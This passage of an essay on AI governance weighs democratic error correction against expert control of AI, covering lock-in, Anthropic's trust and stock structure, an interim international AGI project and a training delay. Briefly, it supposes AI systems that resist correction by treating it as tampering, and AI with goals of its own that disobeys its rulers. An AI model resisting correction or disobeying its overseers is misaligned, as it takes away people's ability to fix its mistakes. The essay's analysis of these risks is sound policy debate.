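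An example shows how this answers the defender of stewardship, who says that experts know more than voters. Suppose a small group of experts has an 80 per cent chance of choosing the right policy for AI and an electorate has only a 60 per cent chance. The experts keep their policy permanently. At each election, the voters have a 50 per cent chance of noticing that a wrong policy is failing and replacing it, and any replacement has a 60 per cent chance of being right. Their chance of having the right policy rises to 72 per cent after one election, 80 per cent after two and 86 per cent after three. Even if they also had a 5 per cent chance at each election of scrapping a right policy by mistake, their chance of having the right one would settle at about 94 per cent, well above the experts' 80 per cent.

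In the same example, the argument fails if the first mistake kills everyone, because there is then no second election and the experts' 80 per cent is better than the voters' 60. Error correction is therefore a strong reply to the accumulation and stewardship arguments, which concern mistakes that people would survive, but it works against the safety argument only for errors that come with a warning.

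Goldstein and Salib imagine a small group of people with good morals who seize power and steer society indefinitely. The group has a 20 per cent chance of success, and if it succeeds, the future reaches half of the best possible value. The seizure is therefore worth 10 per cent of the best possible value on average, less than a quarter of the 45 per cent that markets and democracy would reach for certain. These figures are also invented, and treating the democratic outcome as certain is generous. But on these assumptions, the group would need more than a 90 per cent chance of success for the seizure to have the higher expected value, and few people would be that confident in a group they had not chosen themselves.

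### Whether AI weakens these corrections

All this assumes that elections will continue to decide who governs. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) doubt that they will, even if nobody plans a takeover. They argue that states and economies have served human interests because they needed human workers, soldiers and taxpayers. Once AI can replace these people, a state funded by taxes on AI profits will have little reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that profit from replacing people can also use their wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes further replacement easier.

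Goldstein and Salib reply that such a state would not resemble the oil monarchies that inspired the comparison. An oil monarchy owns the wells, sells the oil abroad, and needs only a few people to run the business. If private citizens owned the AI, the government would depend on them for revenue, as governments do now. Even if one company owned all of it, voters could elect a government that would tax the company heavily or take it over.

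This is a good answer for a country where ownership is widespread or the legislature can still overrule the owners, but it fails for concentrated control. A government that owned the one dominant AI would closely resemble the monarchy that owns the wells, and Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that democratic politics might work very differently there. A company that nobody could effectively check could refuse to pay the tax. Their argument for optimism is therefore also a reason not to give control to a few.

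Another reply is that rulers might have to bargain with their AI systems, as they once did with generals, because the systems could have goals of their own. But rulers would have no need to bargain with systems that reliably obey, and they may not be able to control systems that don't. The reply therefore helps only if AI is disobedient enough to restrain a dictator but not enough to endanger everyone else.

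Rose Hadshar, in an interview that Qureshi wrote up, says that checks and balances evolved over centuries to suit human speeds and abilities, and may not carry over to AI. A court that takes six months to hear a case can't do much about an organisation whose AI workforce could finish the disputed project over a weekend. Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, goes further and argues that after superintelligence, people will have civil liberties only if its controllers allow them. He notes that the most powerful person in the world today has no extraordinary advantage over the tenth most powerful, but superintelligence could change this.

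These are serious objections to Goldstein and Salib's confidence, but they are poor reasons for concentrating control. If AI makes it harder for citizens to correct their rulers, a society should strengthen whatever means they still have of doing so. Dickens would prefer to pause the development of the most advanced AI, and treats every other plan as a fallback.

### How a mistake could become permanent

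Bad governments have usually ended sooner or later. Rulers die, armies change sides, rival countries pull ahead, and the next generation stops believing what it was taught. Lock-in happens when none of these can any longer remove a ruling group or its values. AI could bring this about because software need not age, can preserve instructions exactly, and can watch for dissent without tiring or sympathising with the dissenters.

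Goldstein and Salib think that longtermists exaggerate the danger of lock-in. They discuss an argument by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in which lock-in requires a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. No institution in history has had such power, and regular elections, the separation of powers and individual rights help to prevent one from gaining it. This is reassuring as long as a country keeps these safeguards. But the safety argument requires a controller strong enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, and the better a project could do this, the closer it would come to being a dominant institution.

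Less complete forms of lock-in don't require superintelligence. Schmidt and Barrett point out that many former colonies still struggle with institutions their colonisers left behind. They also cite Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's account of vicious cycles, in which people who profit from an unfair economy gain political influence and use it to keep the economy unfair. A few owners of AI could start such a cycle through ordinary lobbying.

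Even well-meaning controllers could harm later generations. If a committee of respected, well-meaning European statesmen had been able to set the world's institutions permanently in 1900, most of them would have kept the colonies and denied women the vote. Even if they had made everyone much richer, a woman born in Nairobi in 1990 would have had no say in how she was governed. We have no reason to believe that people in the 2020s are free of errors as large as those, and our own are harder for us to identify.

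Goldstein and Salib reply that locked-in values might matter less than people fear, because markets serve buyers well even when sellers are selfish. They admit that this argument is less reassuring to anyone who thinks a good life takes more than getting what one wants. It is also not very reassuring if the controllers decide who may buy and sell.

Lock-in could stop even controllers who wanted to put things right. They would have good reason to build systems that resist tampering, since thieves, rivals and disloyal colleagues might try to change the systems' instructions. If a controller realized thirty years later that the instructions were wrong, the systems would treat an attempt to correct them as tampering too.

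## Whether temporary or mission-bound control passes the test

Some supporters of concentrated control respond to the fear of lock-in by promising that the controllers will rule only for a time, or that a written mission will bind them, so people alive now will make only a limited sacrifice for their successors. This sacrifice sounds like the saving that Rawls requires, but giving up political power differs from saving money in ways that make the promise hard to enforce.

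### Saving wealth and surrendering power

Suppose a town saves a tenth of its income for twenty years to build a reservoir. The next generation inherits the reservoir, and if it thinks a tenth was too much, it can save a twentieth without anyone's permission. Even if the engineers build it badly, the town has lost only a tenth of its income and can still dismiss them.

Suppose the town instead gives five people complete authority over its water for twenty years, because it expects them to plan better than a town meeting would. The authority the townspeople give up does not accumulate for their children, because the five hold it. After twenty years, the next generation inherits a promise that the five will step down. The five may refuse, or hand their authority to heirs they choose. The town will find it hard to make them keep the promise, because enforcing it takes the political power that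 the town gave away.

The contrast is weaker for private saving. A factory that a rich family builds goes to the family's heirs, and a large enough fortune buys political influence. A generation that saves mainly through a few owners therefore passes on some power along with the capital.

People also often hand over power that they can later take back. The chair of the US Federal Reserve, the central bank, has great influence over interest rates, and voters cannot remove him or her. But the chair serves four-year terms, the Senate must confirm each appointment, and Congress can change the law that gives the bank its powers. Temporary control of AI would be much easier to defend if it had similar limits and could also be taken back.

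A deadline alone is not enough for temporary control to pass the test. The Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies, normally for no more than six months, and for about three centuries they gave up the office on time. Sulla and Julius Caesar later held it without that limit after winning civil wars with armies loyal to them, when nobody in Rome was strong enough to enforce the old rule.

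These differences suggest five questions to ask about any arrangement that takes power from people for the sake of later generations:

1. Who bears the burden?
2. Do those people gain from it?
3. Does the sacrifice have a stated end?
4. Who decides that the end has come?
5. Can the people without power enforce it?

Rawls's savings principle does badly on the second question, because the first generation to save gets nothing back. It does well on the last three, because saving stops once just institutions are secure, the electorate judges when that is, and voters who think the government has judged wrongly can replace it. A generation that surrenders its political power may lose all three protections.

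### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is the best-documented example of control that is supposed to be bound by a mission. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people the company affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Its five classes of stock separate financial rights from voting rights.

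| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| F (one share) | A holding company of seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| A | The public and the co-founders | One vote per share, up to 49.9 per cent in total | Yes |
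| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

The company's founders are an unusually clear case of people giving up wealth while keeping power. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but Lichtenberg points out that founders could give away 98 per cent and still have their say over the controlling vote.

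The company's main reason for the structure is that ordinary shareholders might force it to put profit before safety. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the problem with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than Twitter was worth that its directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a public benefit corporation may consider more than the price. Anthropic also describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

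Outside shareholders bear the most obvious burden, since they own most of the company and cannot win a vote against the founders. But they bought their shares knowing this and can sell them. They may also gain from the arrangement. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that since 1980, technology companies with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while companies with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The most promising companies may be the ones able to demand unequal votes, so this doesn't show that unequal votes cause higher returns.

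Everyone else affected by Anthropic's AI has no vote in the company, and had none before the filing. The company offers them a share of the proceeds. *Investing in the public benefit* (Anthropic 2026) commits 5 per cent of the company's shares to a fund that might make large donations or directly pay particular groups, such as workers harmed by AI. The board may add another 2 per cent each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) gives a share price of $88.91 for 20 November. At that price, the first 5 per cent was worth about $75 billion, enough for a single payment of about $9 to everyone alive. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the people the fund is meant to help cannot claim anything from it.

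The founders' special share, and with it their control, disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven left in the holding company. That could take decades, and it depends on when the founders die or leave, not on whether the danger that justified their control has passed. The trust's share has no expiry date. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, is now a trustee. He needed the Senate's consent to serve a second term at the Federal Reserve but needs only his fellow trustees' votes to serve another at the trust.

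Public shareholders do not gain control when the founders leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that the board will then divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, a structure that companies once commonly used to resist hostile takeovers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company after that. He thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

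The trust is the main check on the founders, so its independence from them matters a great deal. The trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and the founders' majority decides three more. Ortutay reports that the trust nominates the seventh, who may have the deciding vote, but that a board committee the founders are likely to control must consent to this director's appointment or removal. Gadinis concludes that trustees who disagreed with the company might not be able to remove a majority of the board. The trustees also have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy.

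Critics have long suspected that others could override the trust. The 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish it. In June, Fortune (2026) described a paper that reached a similar conclusion about a supermajority of investors. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees join them. The company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Flexibility is an advantage, because a trust that nobody could amend would be a small case of lock-in. But here insiders have the flexibility, and the public cannot use it to shorten the insiders' control.

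Outsiders will also find it hard to hold the trust to its terms. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that outside shareholders may enforce the trust agreement only if they hold 10 per cent of a defined set of voting shares for at least a year, and keep holding them throughout the lawsuit. Investors value the company at about $1.5 trillion, so a stake that size would cost tens of billions of dollars. The trustees, the company and the founders' holding company have their own rights to enforce the agreement. The parties best placed to go to court are therefore mostly those it exists to restrain, and people who own no shares depend on others to act for them.

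The mission is hard to enforce because nobody has agreed on how to measure it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come when the public benefit is costly, and that people inside Silicon Valley may not even ask the right questions about it. Anthropic has started to publish an annual assessment. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, writes in the foreword to the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's progress on faith. But the company chose the goals and assessed its own progress, with closing comments from the trust.

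This arrangement may be acceptable for a company, because investors accepted the terms, competitors sell similar products, and a legislature can still overrule both the founders and the trustees. It would fail the test as a way to govern a country, because it would end only when the rulers left, and most people would have no way to make them leave.

### How control of a company could become control of a society

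At present the founders and trustees influence society mostly through the company's AI product, Claude. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) traces their authority over it. They choose the directors, who supervise the executives. The executives and their staff decide how to train and price Claude and which requests it should refuse. A customer who dislikes those decisions can switch to another company's model.

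Forethought's note on AGI and world government describes how this could change. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide which instructions it will follow. The most obvious choice is to let the project's governing board decide when the instructions are unclear or someone wants to change them. If the AGI then improves itself quickly, the board controls systems that nobody else can match. The board might return power to others by publishing the model or giving it to elected leaders, but, as Forethought writes, "that would be the project's choice".

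Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to end up ruling, because its government could stop it. But a government could lose that ability gradually. If its soldiers, investigators and tax inspectors all relied on one company's AI, it could hardly act against the company without the company's help. The government would also struggle to judge the danger if the company kept its most capable models to itself.

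According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A company could follow that plan for ordinary commercial reasons and still advance so quickly that nobody could catch up. Anthropic has promised that its public benefit fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political giving, which removes one way to gain political power, but the promise doesn't cover the founders' personal fortunes.

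If a company did reach that position, its corporate documents would in effect become a constitution. Wise notes that any four of Anthropic's seven founders can direct the founders' majority vote. Citizens would then be like the outside shareholders, except that they never agreed to the terms and could not get out by selling.

### An interim international project

Forethought's proposal for the first AGI project tries to address this possibility in advance. A binding agreement would require the coalition of democracies in charge to renegotiate the agreement's terms after a set number of years. This is closer to a loan of power than anything in Anthropic's filing, because it sets a date for renegotiation and several countries with their own armies and voters have an interest in enforcing it.

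People in countries outside the coalition would bear the heaviest burden, since they would have no say in a project that might come to govern them. Forethought wants them to receive major benefits from AGI and credible reassurances about their sovereignty, partly because countries that fear subjection might steal the model, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. The offer would give them something in return, but no way to enforce the reassurances later.

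A larger coalition would also be harder for outsiders to restrain. If one country ran the project alone, others could threaten war or refuse to supply parts for computer chips until it shared the technology. A coalition could include every country that makes those parts, and it would be stronger in a war. Including several governments in the project therefore protects them from one another but leaves everyone else more exposed.

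Even the members' votes would become less fair with time. Forethought recommends fixing each country's share of the votes at the start, because AGI might make it possible to increase a population very quickly, for instance with digital citizens, and a country could otherwise gain power that way. Suppose two countries begin with 50 million people and ten votes each. If one grows to 500 million, each of its citizens will have a tenth of the influence of a citizen in the other. Forethought acknowledges this problem, which might not matter much over five years but would be a serious injustice over fifty. The case for fixed votes therefore depends on the arrangement actually ending.

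Forethought cites the precedent of Intelsat, which countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its first agreements were interim, and the American member, a company called Comsat, began with about 61 per cent of the votes. The members meant to have permanent arrangements in force by 1970. They were three years late, but the new terms capped any member's vote at 40 per cent, so Comsat gave up its majority.

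That is encouraging, but the United States needed foreign customers and ground stations to run a worldwide network, and it might have lost both if it had refused to compromise. A project with superintelligence might not need anything from anyone else, so it might not have the same reason to compromise.

Temporary control could also outlast its deadline if the members don't agree on what replaces it. Intelsat's interim terms stayed in force until the permanent ones replaced them, so a member that liked them lost nothing by stalling. In MacAskill's version of the AGI project, the United States could use its majority of the votes to block any new settlement it disliked. His draft treaty sets a deadline for an agreement but can't ensure that the members reach one.

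One remedy is to have the project's authority lapse automatically unless the members renew it, so that those who wanted to continue would have to win over the rest. A defender may object that the authority could lapse during an emergency. Short renewals would reduce that risk, especially if each one needed the consent of countries with few votes, or of some countries outside the coalition. The members could also write the end date into the AGI's instructions, but this would achieve little if the governing board could rewrite them alone.

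With such terms, the interim project would come fairly close to what Rawls allows when a society restricts political liberty on the way to restoring it. Its defenders would still have to show that equal limits on everyone would not work. Without those terms, the people who gave up power would depend on the good will of whoever held it at the deadline.

### Delaying a training run

People can also sacrifice for the future without giving anyone new authority. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

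The six-week delay looks much more like saving. Customers wait longer for a better model and investors wait longer for revenue, and in return the company gains time for work that may make later models safer. Nobody's vote counts for less during the delay. If it turns out to be pointless, the company can start the run, and people will have lost some time but will be as able as before to correct the next mistake.

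A six-week pause in training does little for later generations unless researchers use the time to find flaws or protect the model from thieves. Without that work, the pause is like a town leaving its grain in the field, which reduces consumption but saves nothing for the winter.

The burden can still be serious. Suppose a new model would help cure a disease that kills 1,000 people a week. If the delay postponed the cure by the full six weeks, 6,000 people who might have lived would die, and they could not benefit from any added safety. The actual effect is probably much smaller. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days. If it also postponed useful capabilities by two and a half days, the death toll in the example would be about 360. By the same estimate, the world would gain only a few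 days to prepare.

Rawls would ask whether the least advantaged people could accept such a burden. Many might, because an AI disaster would kill them too. Very long delays are harder to justify to someone who is already ill, for the same reason that Rawls rejects very high saving rates in a poor society.

Delaying training differs from delaying release. While Anthropic postpones a training run, nobody has the new model. If it trains a model but withholds it from the public, its own staff may still be able to use it, and the gap between the company and everyone else can grow. Amodei's announcement included both kinds, since Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. That narrows the gap a little, but a long pause in release,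 with unrestricted use inside the company, would raise the same worries as concentrated control.

Sharma asked in October who at an AI company can insist on a delay, and whether the decision would survive the chief executive's objection. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and an officer responsible for safety make the final judgment on whether its risk assessments, and the plans based on them, are adequate. The board and the trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' AI creates much of the danger anyway. Sharma recommends that companies work out in advance what a 90-day delay would cost, so that they can afford one. The public has no part in these decisions, so it could not have required Anthropic to wait and cannot hold the company to its date in January.

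This hardly matters when one company delays its own work, because a company has no general duty to build a more powerful model and its customers can go elsewhere. But because they can, a delay by one company also achieves little if its rivals carry on. Mowshowitz read the October filing as a sign that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and Anthropic's delay a month later was short.

If all the leading companies agreed to wait, the delay would do more for safety, but customers would have no alternative. A few executives would then decide how long society should go without new medicines to reduce a risk to later generations. Rawls leaves such decisions about the rate of saving to the electorate. Citizens would still have their votes, however, and a legislature could still shorten the delay, extend it or make it binding on companies that refused to join. The executives would gain real political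 power only if they could impose the delay on others, for example by controlling the supply of chips, and no legislature could stop them.

The same objection applies to going faster. A handful of executives also chose the pace of AI development so far, and no electorate voted for it. Someone who thinks it undemocratic for Anthropic to wait six weeks should find it at least as undemocratic for a company to start a dangerous training run, since later voters can make up for lost time more easily than they can undo a disaster.
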